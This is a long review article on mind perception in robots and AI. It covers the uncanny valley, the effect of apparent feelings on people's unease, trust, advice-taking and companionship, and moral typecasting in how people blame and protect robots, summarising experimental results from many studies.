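Some robots unsettle people, and researchers disagree about whether a robot's looks or its apparent mind is responsible. Most of their work starts from the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. He imagined a graph of how much people like a robot against how human it looks. Liking rises until the robot looks nearly human, then drops sharply into the valley, and recovers only when the robot closely resembles a real person.

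Ratajczyk (2025), in *Perceiving Artificial Agents*, recounts Mori's example of a prosthetic hand. Someone can have an especially strong uncanny feeling if they shake the hand thinking it is living and then realize it is artificial. Mori expected movement to strengthen the feeling, but he did not run any studies.

Later research supports only parts of the curve. Ratajczyk analyzed more than 220,000 YouTube comments and found that they became more negative the more human the robots looked, with a valley only for facial features. The far side of the valley is hard to test because, as Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) point out in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, hardly any robots in current research look human enough.

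### Robots that seem to feel

Several proposed explanations for this unease don't involve minds. Human-like robots might remind people of death, for example, or their faces might look subtly wrong. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed instead that a human-like appearance is unnerving because it leads people to think the robot can feel. Like Koban and Banks, they think people expect machines to act but not to feel, so a face that suggests feeling violates a deep expectation.

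Gray and Wegner ran three experiments. In each, they asked people to rate how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), then averaged the three ratings.

| What people saw or read about | Average unease |
|---|---|
| The robot Kaspar from behind, with its wiring visible | 1.32 |
| Kaspar from the front, with its face visible | 1.77 |
| An ordinary but very powerful computer | 1.22 |
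| A computer that can plan and control itself | 1.36 |
| A computer that can feel hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |
| A normal man | 1.88 |
| A man who can't plan or make goals | 1.98 |
| A man who can't feel pain, pleasure or fear | 2.88 |

In the first experiment, 120 people each watched one 12-second video of Kaspar. Broadbent and colleagues noted that those who saw its face perceived more experience in it (1.71 against 1.30 on a five-point scale) but not more agency. People who perceived more experience also felt more uneasy. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, and concluded that perceived experience explained at least part of the face's effect on unease.

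However, the researchers controlled only which side of Kaspar people saw, so they didn't directly control how much feeling people perceived in it. An odd face could have disturbed viewers and also made the robot seem able to feel, without the perceived feeling causing the unease. Two views of one robot also can't show an uncanny valley, because that would require a still more human-looking robot that people liked better.

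The second experiment removed the face to address the question of cause. Forty-five people read a description of a supercomputer, and only the version that could feel made them uneasy. The description of feeling was the stronger manipulation, since it raised perceived experience by 3.5 points while the description of planning raised perceived agency by 2.1. That can't explain the whole difference in unease, which rose by about 2 points for feeling and 0.14 for planning.

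The third experiment tested the reverse prediction that, if people expect human beings to feel, a person without feelings should also be unsettling. The 44 participants saw a picture of a man with one of three descriptions, and those told he couldn't feel were the most uneasy. Gray and Wegner connect him to the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like an ordinary person but has no conscious experience. Such a man might also seem dangerous, as a psychopath does, so broken expectations are not the only possible reason for the unease.

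When Gray and Wegner asked 28 other people which capacities characterize typical humans and typical computers, feeling distinguished the two no more than agency did, which leaves a gap in their explanation. They reply that people implicitly expect feeling, more than agency, to set humans apart, and cite their own unpublished test, in which people associated the "human mind" more strongly with words about feeling than with words about agency. They also acknowledge that monkeys show a version of the uncanny valley, which suggests that perceiving a mind is not always the cause of the unease.

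### Tools, agents and experiencers

Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020), in *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, applied the idea to robots in four online experiments. People read about a new generation of robots described as tools, as agents that could plan ahead and control themselves, or as experiencers that could feel. The experiencers seemed eerier than the agents, and the agents seemed eerier than the tools. Gray and Wegner also found that the ability to feel made a machine more unnerving, but in their study a planning computer was not significantly more unnerving than an ordinary one. Only about 15 people read each of their descriptions, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

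The differences shrank when the robot was going to work in nursing. People may expect a nurse to have feelings, or at least see a use for them. Describing the robot as male or female did not change the pattern.

Grundke and colleagues have since repeated the comparison in two larger experiments, with their hypotheses registered in advance. They introduced a robot called Ellix either as a simple tool or as a machine that could think and feel. On a seven-point eeriness scale, the Ellix described as having a mind scored 3.38 against the tool's 1.91 among 391 German speakers, and 3.78 against 2.40 among 617 Americans. By the usual convention, the first difference (0.98 standard deviations) is large and the second (0.74) is close to large. The difference was bigger among people with negative attitudes to robots and smaller among people who enjoy technology, but even they found the Ellix with a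 mind eerier.

These experiments can't separate the effects of agency and experience, because the Ellix with a mind had both. It was also described as able to act and feel independently, while the other Ellix was programmed by people and only followed their instructions. Some of the unease could therefore be about a machine that nobody controls.

### The line between humans and machines

A related explanation is that people like to think of humans as distinct, so they feel threatened by a robot that blurs the line between humans and machines. Ferrari and colleagues (2016) found support for this explanation. *I, Robot* (Müller, Gao and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a robot's apparent mind blurs that line the way its appearance does.

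In three studies, 55, 60 and 67 people, mostly female students, rated pictures of 12 robots. Four were plainly mechanical, four were humanoids with a head and limbs but no skin or hair, and four were androids that are hard to tell from people. Participants rated how human each robot looked, how much it made them wonder what separates robots from humans, and how much it might damage people and human identity, for example by harming human relationships. In the second and third studies, they also rated each robot on the 18 capacities from the 2007 survey.

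In all three studies, the blurred line accounted for the differences in perceived damage between types of robot. Human looks in turn accounted for the blurring in eight of nine comparisons, perceived agency in three of six, and perceived experience in one of six. Müller and colleagues conclude that looks threaten the distinction more consistently than an apparent mind does. Still, people who saw more agency or experience in a robot tended to think it more damaging. All 12 correlations were positive, from .13 to .49, though only seven were statistically significant.

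The result for looks may come partly from overlap between the questions. Someone who agrees that "I could easily mistake the robot for a real person" will naturally also wonder what separates robots from people. Perceived damage also differs from eeriness, since someone could think a robot threatens human relationships without finding it creepy.

If the need to feel distinct matters, people who think of humans as special should react more strongly, but the evidence is mixed. Ratajczyk had people meet four characters in a virtual café, ranging from robotic to human-looking. Those who believed more strongly in human uniqueness found the most uncanny character eerier than others did. Grundke and colleagues expected something similar from people with strong monotheistic beliefs, but religious belief did not significantly widen the difference between the two versions of Ellix in either experiment.

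### When more mind means less unease

Quadflieg, Ul-Haq and Mavridis (2016), in *Now you feel it, now you don't*, tested Gray and Wegner's claim in a wider range of situations and found nearly the opposite. In their online study, 155 people saw 40 pictures of the same type of robot interacting with a person, for example by giving directions, hugging someone or donating money to a beggar. They rated the robot in each picture on seven-point scales, including reassuring to eerie, intelligent to unintelligent, and able to unable to have emotions.

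Viewers found the robot less eerie the more intelligent and the more emotionally capable it seemed. The link with emotions was weak and disappeared once the researchers controlled for how animate and human-like the robot seemed. Viewers also found the robot less believable the more emotional it seemed, so feelings in a machine apparently surprised them, but the surprise did not make them uneasy.

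In a laboratory study, 106 people rated 20 of these scenes and 20 matching scenes in which a person took the robot's place. They also rated how useful, considerate and dynamic each robot or person seemed. The people in the scenes seemed eerier the less capable of emotion they looked, which agrees with Gray and Wegner's third experiment. For robots, eeriness was not linked to how capable of emotion they looked. Robots seemed eerier when they looked less intelligent, less considerate or, above all, less useful.

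Both studies are correlational. Participants rated each picture on eight or more scales in a row, so a robot that made a good impression may have received better scores on everything. Quadflieg and colleagues argue against this explanation because likeability and eeriness followed different patterns. For example, emotional robots were more likeable in the laboratory study but not less eerie. This shows that the ratings reflect more than one general impression, but it doesn't show that usefulness itself makes people less uneasy.

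### Why the studies disagree

The conflict probably arises mostly from how people learned about the robot's feelings. Gray and Wegner's readers had to accept that a computer feels hunger and fear, and they rated its experience at 4.5 out of 5. In Quadflieg and colleagues' studies, people saw a robot in a friendly pose and judged how emotional it looked. A viewer can see warmth in a robot's hug without believing that the robot feels anything. The descriptions may therefore measure how people would react to a machine that really felt, while the pictures may measure how they react to one that only appears to feel.

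A 2024 meta-regression by Karl MacDorman is consistent with this. A meta-regression compares results across many studies to find which study features go with larger effects. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), MacDorman found that a machine's appearance often affected eeriness more than descriptions of its capacity to feel did, and that the effect of a description became negligible when people could also see the machine. Kaspar was visible, and its face had a much smaller effect than the feeling computer did, though people also perceived much less feeling in Kaspar.

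Two virtual reality experiments conflict on whether characters that seem to have minds make people uneasy. Jang and colleagues describe one by Stein and Ohler, in which empathic virtual characters seemed eerier when viewers believed they were autonomous AIs than when they believed people controlled them. The characters did not seem more human or attractive in either case, so looks can't explain the difference. Ratajczyk also varied whether people thought an AI or a human user controlled a character, and made the character look either robotic or human. The robotic one seemed eerier, but who people thought controlled it made no reliable difference by itself. Both experiments used virtual characters rather than robots, and people can believe that an AI controls a character without believing that the character can feel.

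Differences in measurement explain less. Quadflieg and colleagues' online scale treated eerie as the opposite of reassuring, so a robot that was just not comforting would have scored as somewhat eerie. In the laboratory, they asked only about eeriness and posted a definition above the screen. The weak link between emotion and lower eeriness disappeared, but the link between emotion and higher eeriness that Gray and Wegner would predict did not appear.

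The robot's purpose also seems to matter. Quadflieg and colleagues suggest that people feel uneasy when a robot's apparent mind doesn't fit its role. They cite a 2014 study by Waytz and Norton in which a robot supposedly capable of emotions seemed less eerie as a social worker than as a data analyst. This fits Appel and colleagues' nursing result, and it could also explain why the supercomputer made people so uneasy, since a computer doesn't need to feel hunger to do its job. Gray and Wegner's account could fit both sets of results if it allowed that people expect some machines to have feelings and others not to.

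Researchers could test these explanations together by showing people the same robot in a job that calls for feelings and in one that doesn't, with and without the claim that the robot can feel. None of the experiments above varied both the claim and the job while people could see the robot.

### A machine that talks about its feelings

Jang and colleagues varied a machine's looks and its apparent feelings together, though they used a chat program instead of a robot. They had 193 Korean university students take part in a scripted counseling session with an AI called Cure. Students saw either a photograph of a woman or an image of a faceless device beside Cure's messages, and replied by clicking prewritten messages.

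The researchers also varied how much Cure disclosed about itself. It gave students information as plain fact, recounted a painful experience someone else had told it about, or described the experience and the hurt as its own. In a separate check, 41 adults read all three versions and attributed more experience to Cure with each successive version (averages of 3.24, 3.78 and 4.34). The table shows how close students felt to Cure on a scale from 1 to 7, adjusted for what they already thought about the minds of AI counselors.

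| Disclosure | Faceless device | Photograph of a woman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 2.90 |
| Someone else's experience | 4.21 | 3.35 |
| Its own painful feelings | 3.45 | 4.11 |

As Cure's disclosures deepened, students' feelings of closeness to the faceless device rose and then fell. With the photograph, closeness was highest when Cure claimed painful feelings of its own. Students did not judge the deepest disclosure more inappropriate than the others, so they were apparently not reacting to bad manners.

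Jang and colleagues argue that a claim to deep feelings clashes with a machine-like appearance but not with a human one. They presented Cure to everyone as an AI, so if they are right, the expectation that machines don't feel depends on a machine's appearance as well as on knowing that it is a machine. That is a problem for the simplest version of Gray and Wegner's account, in which any machine that seems to feel should be unnerving.

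The peak for the faceless device depends on one group of 31 students. The researchers had removed 21 others from that group because unusually many responses arrived in a short time and differed systematically from the rest. The middle and last versions also differ in whose experience they describe, so students may have responded to the change of speaker as well as to the depth of feeling.

Jang and colleagues did not measure eeriness. Students may have felt less close to the faceless Cure because its pain seemed creepy, or because they didn't believe it was in pain.

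## Does mind perception change how people trust, use and keep company with robots?

People may have to decide whether to rely on a robot, take its advice or spend time with it. To show that perceived mind affects these decisions, researchers have to change how much mind people see in a robot and then compare groups. If they only measure perceived mind, something else about the people, such as their knowledge of computers, could explain both their ratings and their behavior. Much of the research on trust, use and companionship only measures perceived mind, and several attempts to change it only partly worked.

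### A car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) randomly assigned 100 people to one of three cars in a driving simulator. The first was an ordinary car. The second controlled its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained its features. The third was the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice that gave almost the same explanations. The researchers defined trust as confidence that the car would drive competently, rather than belief in its good intentions.

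After a first drive, participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate events and plan a route. They also answered eight questions about trust. During a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash the researchers had made virtually unavoidable. The researchers measured how much each person's heart rate rose and how startled the person looked, reasoning that people who trust a car stay calmer. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

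| Measure | Iris against the plain self-driving car | Plain self-driving car against the ordinary car |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind | 0.65 | 1.44 |
| Overall trust | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Trust in the questionnaire | Not significant | 0.98 |
| Calmness in the crash | 0.68 | Not significant |
| Liking | Not significant | 0.67 |

This experiment supports the claim that the name, gender and voice caused people to see more mind in the car and to trust it more overall. It is less certain that people trusted Iris more because they saw more mind in it. A mediation analysis fitted that explanation, but it included the ordinary car, which can't plan a route or anticipate anything, so part of the link may arise because a self-driving car does more. The voice might also have calmed people without changing how much mind they saw in the car, since only their reactions to the crash clearly differed between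 Iris and the plain self-driving car.

The four questions about mind mostly concern agency. Most drivers probably took even "feel what was happening around it" to mean sensing traffic, so the experiment can't show whether people would trust a car more or less if it seemed to have emotions.

### When a robot apologizes

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, measured agency and experience separately. They recruited 400 Americans online to work in a virtual warehouse, where a simulated robot fetched 10 boxes and each participant checked their serial numbers. For four of the five groups, the robot brought the wrong box three times. After each mistake it apologized, denied fault, promised to do better or stayed silent, depending on the group. The fifth group's robot made no mistakes.

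Esterwood and Robert expected a robot's apology to seem sincere only if the robot could feel regret, and its promise to mean something only if it could form intentions. Participants rated the robot's agency and experience after a short training session, before the main task. The table shows how much better trust held up after a mistake for each extra point of perceived experience.

| The robot's response | Change in trust per point of perceived experience | Significantly different from silence? |
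|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.15 | |
| Denial | 0.32 | No |
| Apology | 0.44 | Yes |
| Promise | −0.01 | No |

Apologies worked better on people who thought the robot could feel. Esterwood and Robert conclude the same about denials because the effect for denials is reliably above zero. But people who see feelings in a robot may be more forgiving even when it says nothing, so silence is a better comparison than zero. The effect for denials did not differ significantly from the effect for silence.

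Perceived agency made no significant difference to any of the responses, including promises. The researchers suggest that a robot with apparent intentions also seems more responsible for its mistakes, which could cancel out any benefit.

Random assignment supports causal claims about the effects of what the robot said, but not about the effects of its perceived mind, because the researchers did not vary how much feeling people saw in it. They did control for people's general tendency to trust, which rules out one alternative explanation.

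### Who uses a care robot

Perceived agency was associated with more trust in the car but less use of a healthcare robot in an Auckland retirement village. *The contribution of people's attitudes and perceptions* (Stafford, 2013; also published as a journal article in 2014) reports a two-week trial in which residents could use a wheeled robot that measured blood pressure, gave medication reminders, made phone calls, and played songs and memory games. Of the 25 participants, whose average age was 86, 11 used the robot.

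Residents rated the robot's agency on six items, for a possible total of 6 to 42. Those who used the robot gave it an average of 14.5, and those who did not gave it 22.3. This is a large difference (a partial eta squared of .38, where .14 counts as large). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much experience they perceived in the robot.

Stafford suggests that people may be wary of a robot that can think and plan but seems to lack compassion. However, residents who used the robot also had more experience with computers and better attitudes toward robots than those who didn't. Someone who knows computers well may see less mind in a robot and also be more willing to try one. The agency comparison is also uncertain, because its statistics correspond to complete answers from only 11 people.

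Residents who tried the robot showed the opposite pattern. Those who saw more agency or experience in it were keener to use it again (correlations of .68 for agency and .62 for experience). Perhaps an apparent mind worries people who haven't met the robot but makes it better company for those who have. There were only about 11 users, though, so the true correlation for agency could be anywhere from about .1 to .9. Stafford also concludes that users saw less mind in the robot after trying it, but that change was not statistically significant.

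### Forgiving service robots

In hotels and shops, customers seem to be more satisfied with robots that appear to have feelings. *Robots at work* (Yam, Bigman and colleagues, 2021) reports a field study in the world's first robot-staffed hotel and a laboratory experiment with a service robot. Customers were generally more satisfied when they anthropomorphized the robots, and perceived experience, but not perceived agency, accounted for this link. When a robot made a mistake, customers who thought it more capable of feeling stayed more satisfied.

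The researchers had expected customers to react worse to a failure when they perceived more agency in the robot, but perceived agency had no significant effect on their reactions. This matches the warehouse study, in which a robot's apparent feelings softened the effect of its mistakes but its apparent intentions did not. In both studies, the claim about feelings is based on differences in what people happened to perceive, so it is weaker than if the researchers had changed those perceptions experimentally.

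A robot does not earn forgiveness just by looking human. Huang and Lo (2025), in *Human vs. robot service provider agents in service failures*, found that people were less forgiving of more human-like service agents, but only when the problem was how the service was delivered. A summary of other experiments by Singapore Management University reports that the difference between humanoid and other robots disappeared when the core service failed, for example when a hotel had overbooked its rooms. Humanoid robots could recover from a failure with a sincere apology and an explanation, but the same words from other robots did not work because customers felt that these robots lacked warmth.

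These findings fit with those of Yam and colleagues if customers expect warmth from a robot that looks human and then judge it by whether it seems warm. A curt or slow humanoid would then disappoint them more than a machine that never looked friendly.

Customers may sometimes prefer a robot with less mind. SERVSIG's *Can robots be better than humans* (2021), a summary of research on service robots and embarrassment, reports that people find robots more discreet than human staff because dealing with them is more neutral and less emotional. The robot's role matters too. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Yam writes that people see robots as friends when the robots can serve them, and as threats when they can criticize or replace them.

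### Taking a robot's advice

Lefkeli, Akgun and colleagues (2018), in *Mind in the Machine*, tried to vary agency and experience independently. They had 49 students make choices beside Cozmo, a toy-sized robot with an animated face. Some choices were matters of taste, such as the color of a piece of clothing, and others had a right answer, such as which of two price tags offered the bigger discount. On seven of every ten questions, Cozmo recommended the option the student had not picked, and the student could then switch.

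When Cozmo displayed more emotion, students changed their choices about taste more often. Displaying more agency had no significant effect, but it also did not change how much agency students saw in the robot. Thirty-four students asked beforehand expected a robot to score about 6.7 out of 10 for agency and 3.3 for experience. Lefkeli and colleagues think the high expectations for agency left little room to raise it further.

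When they took these expectations into account, the effect on taste disappeared and a different one appeared for questions with a right answer. On these questions, students changed their answers most often when Cozmo displayed high agency and low experience. This suggests that a robot's apparent feelings make its advice more persuasive on matters of taste but less persuasive on matters of fact.

The evidence for this is thin. The later analysis had only eight or nine people in each of the four groups, and the researchers added the question about expectations partway through the study. The result for taste is also hard to assess, because its published statistics don't match a sample of 49.

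### Feeling in control beside a robot

People who work alongside a robot may also feel partly in control of what it does. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results the sense of agency, which differs from the agency people perceive in a robot.

Researchers often measure the sense of agency through a timing illusion called intentional binding. When someone presses a key and a tone follows, they tend to judge the keypress as slightly closer in time to the tone than it was. The illusion can also occur when people watch someone else press the key. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, tested whether it occurs with the humanoid robot iCub.

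Participants watched a clock hand move around a clock face. In one part of the experiment, they pressed a key whenever they liked and then reported where the hand had been at that moment. In the other, they reported where the hand had been when iCub pressed a key. In some blocks the keypress produced a tone a quarter of a second later, and in others there was no tone.

In the published estimates from 31 people, the tone shifted the judged time of their own keypress by about 19 milliseconds and of iCub's by about 11. Roselli and colleagues call the effects comparable because the difference between them was not significant. But that difference was right at the threshold (*p* = .05), so people may well feel less control over iCub's actions than over their own.

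Before the task, participants also completed a questionnaire on how readily they attribute intentions to robots. Those who attributed intentions more readily showed a stronger shift for iCub's keypresses (*p* = .03). The researchers propose that seeing the robot as acting on purpose strengthens the perceived link between its action and the result. They report that an earlier experiment with Cozmo, which doesn't look human, found a similar relationship.

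The iCub experiment didn't vary the attribution of intentions, so the relationship is only a correlation. A stronger link between a keypress and a tone is also not quite the same as a feeling of control, because people could expect the tone to follow without feeling that they helped produce it. The task had no shared goal either, so it can't show whether people feel in control of a robot when they carry a table with it.

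### Keeping company with a chatbot

Banks and Li used a chatbot, rather than a robot, to test whether people need to see a mind in a machine to consider it a possible companion. The 46 participants, only two of whom regularly used an AI companion, read a description of a Replika character called Jackie and then chatted with it for 15 minutes. Half read that Jackie "thinks" and has deep emotion, while the others read that it computes and has no mind or emotion behind its responses.

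The researchers measured two sides of companionability. Connective coordination is the feeling of being in step with a companion and of caring for each other, and eudaimonic exchange is the feeling that a companion inspires people or makes them better. Jackie scored low on both, at 2.55 and 3.29 out of 7.

People who had read the minded description rated Jackie significantly higher for connection, but not for inspiration. Banks and Li report a gap in connection of 0.42 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which would not be significant with 46 people. Their other statistics imply a gap of about 0.8 points, or 0.6 standard deviations.

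The researchers varied the description experimentally, so the study supports a causal claim about the text, but they found only tentative signs that the text changed how much mind people saw in Jackie. In the minded group, 12 of the 23 people chose a description of Jackie as a warm, empathetic entity, when about nine would be expected if the text had made no difference. The minded text also included a promise of "meaningful social connections", so it may have raised the connection ratings directly.

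Participants had also rated the minds of AI systems in general before reading about Jackie. These ratings are only measurements, but they suggest that agency and experience matter for different reasons:

- **Perceived agency** went with inspiration, which explained 12 percent of the variance in agency ratings that connection did not.
- **Perceived experience** went with connection, which explained 11 percent of the variance in experience ratings that inspiration did not.

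So people may value a machine that can think for what it adds to their lives, and feel connected to one that seems able to feel. These responses are probably not so separate, because ratings of connection and inspiration correlated at .78. The researchers also did not test whether agency was linked more strongly to inspiration than to connection.

Banks and Li also examined whether well-being changed these links. Loneliness made little or no difference. The link between agency and inspiration seemed stronger in people who felt their lives had meaning, but this was the largest of eight exploratory results and was not statistically significant (*p* = .12). It only weakly supports their concern that AI companions may mostly benefit people who are already doing well.

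Perceived mind may make companionship with robots easier, but it may not be necessary, since people who touched a humanoid robot felt closer to it without seeing more mind in it.

### When a robot seems more capable than it is

A designer can make a robot seem to have more of a mind without making it more capable, for example by adding a voice. Iris drove exactly as well as the plain self-driving car, so its driving can't explain the extra trust it received. Waytz, Heafner and Epley see that extra trust as an advantage, since a safe car is little use if people refuse to ride in it. This is reasonable if people trust good self-driving cars too little. But if the car drives badly, the same voice could lead people to rely on it when they should take the wheel.

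The warehouse experiment is a clearer example. The robot got three boxes in ten wrong whether it apologized or not, so people whose trust recovered after an apology were trusting a robot no more reliable than before. Esterwood and Robert warn that effective apologies could put people at physical risk if the robot can't do better. They also note that some scholars consider it deceptive to encourage people to believe a robot has feelings.

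Overestimating a robot's agency probably leads to different mistakes than overestimating its experience. Someone who overestimates its agency may give it a task that is too hard for it, while someone who overestimates its experience may take an apology as a sign that it regrets the mistake and will try harder next time. None of these experiments varied a robot's apparent mind and its reliability separately, which researchers would need to do to find out how far either kind of overestimate leads to misplaced trust.

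A mismatch can also lead people to stop using a robot. Workplace Insight (2021) reports that Japan's Henn-na Hotel withdrew a robot assistant that mistook guests' snoring for requests.

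## How does mind perception bear on blame and moral concern?

People may blame a care robot that knocks someone over, or they may blame its maker or nobody. They may also object when someone kicks a robot, or not care. Much of the psychological research on these reactions draws on moral typecasting, a theory that Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner developed for judgments about people.

Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral Typecasting*, observe that moral acts usually involve two parties, a moral agent who acts and a moral patient who is acted on. A theft needs both a thief (the agent) and a victim (the patient), since without a thief the object is only lost, and without a victim it is only acquired. Nobody is normally both in the same act, and Gray and Wegner argue that people extend this division to their view of someone in general. People think someone they see as a doer of good or evil is less sensitive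 to pain and pleasure, and someone they see as a sufferer is less responsible.

In one study, 69 people read that Sam pushed a tray of glasses off a table and that a shard cut Roger's leg. Pictures showed each character as either 5 or 25 years old. Participants held Sam less responsible if he was 5, and thought the cut hurt Roger more if he was 5. But no participant rated the same character on both responsibility and pain. The study shows that youth can lower judgments of responsibility and raise judgments of pain, but not that blaming someone makes them seem less able to suffer.

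### Predictions for robots

The 2007 survey suggested a simpler idea, that people hold an entity responsible if they see it as having agency and want to protect it if they see it as capable of experience. If so, people would blame a robot more if it seemed to plan its actions, and protect it more if it seemed to feel pain. They could do both with the same robot, as they do with adult humans.

Under typecasting, people who see something as an agent are also less likely to see it as a patient, and vice versa. People who blame a robot should therefore see less feeling in it and care less if someone damages it, and people who pity it should blame it less. Under the same theory, people expect an agent to come with a patient and a patient to come with an agent. If someone hurts a robot on purpose, there is an agent but no obvious patient, so people should see more feeling in the robot.

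People usually see moderate agency and very little experience in robots, so typecasting implies that robots should be easy to blame and easy to mistreat. The low moral concern for AI systems in the 2025 ratings by Ladak and colleagues fits this. But perceived experience predicted moral responsibility about as well as perceived agency did, which we would not expect if the roles of moral agent and moral patient compete, as typecasting holds.

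Competition between the roles also seems to conflict with the finding that agency and experience are separate dimensions. Gray and Wegner answer that the axes of the 2007 map can be rotated by 45 degrees. One axis then measures how much mind something has overall, and the other measures whether it has more agency or more experience. Typecasting concerns only the balance between the two, so a woman can still have more of both than a frog.

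Critics have questioned both the theory and the data. Arico (2012) argues in *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting* that defining morality by an agent and a patient is too narrow. For example, some people condemn acts with no apparent victim. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) address such cases in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, arguing that people perceive suffering even in acts that look harmless. In a 2020 poster about a planned replication, Xiao noted that the original studies had too few participants, relied on single questions and had not yet been replicated.

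### Blaming a robot

One simple way to test the link between agency and blame is to vary how much control a robot seems to have over its failures. In *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019), people judged NAO robots that failed through an apparent lack of either effort or ability. They saw more agency in the robots that didn't seem to try and, to a lesser extent, held them more responsible. This supports the predicted link, although people might blame apparent laziness directly, without first deciding that the robot has more of a mind.

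It is harder to say whether people would see more or less of a mind in a robot that attacks someone. In fiction, a robot's decision to harm a person often proves that it has acquired a mind, and in typecasting, people likewise see wrongdoers as agents. But research on dehumanization, the denial of human qualities to others, suggests the reverse. Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *The Agency of Harmful Agents*, found that people denied agency to those who did harm.

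In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Küster (2020) tested the two accounts in three experiments, each comparing a robot that deliberately harmed an old man with one that did not.

| What people saw | Perceived agency of the harmful robot | Perceived experience of the harmful robot |
|---|---|---|
| Text: a care robot attacks a man who trips, or fails to support him (125 people) | Lower | No significant difference |
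| Picture: a robot attacks a falling man with a club, reaches out to help, or does nothing (112 people) | No significant difference | Lower than the helpful robot (2.67 against 3.39 out of 7), but close to the idle one (2.42) |
| Animation: a robot or a person kicks a man in the back, or runs to help him (129 people) | Lower | Lower |

Swiderska and Küster conclude that people dehumanize harmful robots instead of seeing more mind in them. Their results count against the idea that violence makes a robot seem to have more of a mind, but they are a weaker test of typecasting. That theory counts both helpers and attackers as moral agents, so it doesn't predict that an attacker will seem more agentic than a helper. Only the picture experiment included a robot that did nothing, and in that experiment the agency ratings did not differ significantly.

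The agency questions may also have lowered the harmful robot's score. Two of the seven items were understanding right from wrong and understanding others. Someone could easily rate a robot that kicks an old man low on both while believing that it planned the kick. In the animation experiment, people rated the kick as more intentional than the help (6.30 against 4.52 out of 7). In the text experiment, they rated neither the attack nor the failure to help as very intentional (2.86 and 2.40), so the story may not have conveyed the difference between deliberate and accidental harm.

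Swiderska and Küster asked people how wrong the robot's action was, but none of the three experiments measured how much people blamed it. In the animations, people's ratings of wrongness did not differ significantly between the robot and a person. People thought the old man suffered slightly less when he was with a robot (5.68 against 6.09), and the researchers suggest that harm from a lesser mind seems less serious. But these averages include the scenes in which the robot or person was helping him, so the difference may have little to do with harm.

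Typecasting could also explain why customers in the hotel study forgave robots that seemed able to feel, since it predicts that people blame moral patients less. But that study measured satisfaction, and satisfied customers may still think a mistake was the robot's fault.

### Sacrificing a robot to save people

Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and colleagues (2019) tested whether people are less willing to put a robot at risk when it seems to have feelings. Adults imagined a dilemma in which they could endanger one individual to save a group of injured people, as LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* describes. In the first experiment, the individual was a human, a human-looking robot or a machine-like robot, according to the commentary *Caring About Robots* (2019). Participants also read either a neutral story about the individual or one that gave it human attributes.

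*What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a summary from Radboud University, reports that people were more willing to sacrifice robots than humans. They were less willing to sacrifice a robot if it looked human or if the story gave it thoughts, pain and emotions. In the second experiment, the researchers described either the robot's ability to act on its own initiative or its feelings. The description of feelings made people more reluctant to sacrifice the robot, as the link between experience and protection predicts.

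The researchers chose which story each person read, so these experiments give better evidence than a correlation would that believing a robot has feelings increases concern for it. Some of the effect may arise because the story makes the robot a character while the injured people remain anonymous, and readers hesitate to sacrifice a character. That can't explain all of it, because a story about the robot's initiative also makes it a character and had less effect. However, the dilemma was imaginary, and the stories stated that the robot had feelings, whereas people who meet a real robot have to decide for themselves whether it does.

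### Harm that creates a mind

The experiments on sacrifice varied how much mind a robot seemed to have and measured people's concern for it. In *The Harm-Made Mind*, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) instead varied how someone treated a victim and measured how much mind people saw in the victim. In four of their experiments, where the victims were a patient in a vegetative state, a robot and a corpse, people saw more mind in the victim when someone had harmed the victim on purpose.

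The Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* describes a story in which a nurse deliberately unplugs a patient's food supply. People who read this story attributed more mind to the patient than people who read that she did her job, even though the patient's condition was the same in both stories. Typecasting predicts that people will fill in a mind here, since a cruel act seems to require someone who suffers from it. In a fifth experiment, however, people attributed less mind to conscious victims after they were harmed.

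Later studies of robots have only partly replicated the effect. The 2024 paper *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* reports two replications in which people thought a robot was more capable of pain if someone had harmed it. Perceiving more capacity for pain was associated with perceiving more mind overall, but when the researchers controlled for perceived pain, harm lowered perceived mind.

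In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) showed 253 people pictures of a human or robotic face, with or without a burn, with a hand holding out either a taser or a flower. People rated the face's capacity for feelings and consciousness from 1 to 7. The table shows ratings averaged across the taser and flower pictures.

| | No burn | Burn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face | 4.12 | 4.90 | 0.78 |
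| Robotic face | 2.13 | 2.35 | 0.22 |

The burn raised ratings significantly across the two faces together. For the robotic face alone, the increase was small enough to be due to chance, with only about 60 people seeing each version. Ratings of the human face rose at least as much as those of the robotic one, although the fifth experiment by Ward and colleagues suggests they should have fallen. The burn may also have raised ratings by making the faces look like living tissue, especially as the researchers used the same skin texture for both. Whether the hand held a taser or a flower made no significant difference to perceived mind, so this experiment doesn't show that cruelty matters.

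Helping a robot may also lead people to see more mind in it. Küster and Swiderska cite a 2017 experiment by Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa in which people did so after imagining that they helped one.

### What the correlations can't show

Suppose a survey finds that people who think a robot can feel pain also object when someone kicks it. Three explanations would produce this correlation. The natural one is that people object because they think the robot can feel pain. "The Harm-Made Mind" suggests that some of them objected first, and came to see the robot as able to suffer because kicking it seemed cruel. Or a cute face may have made the robot seem both sensitive and worth protecting.

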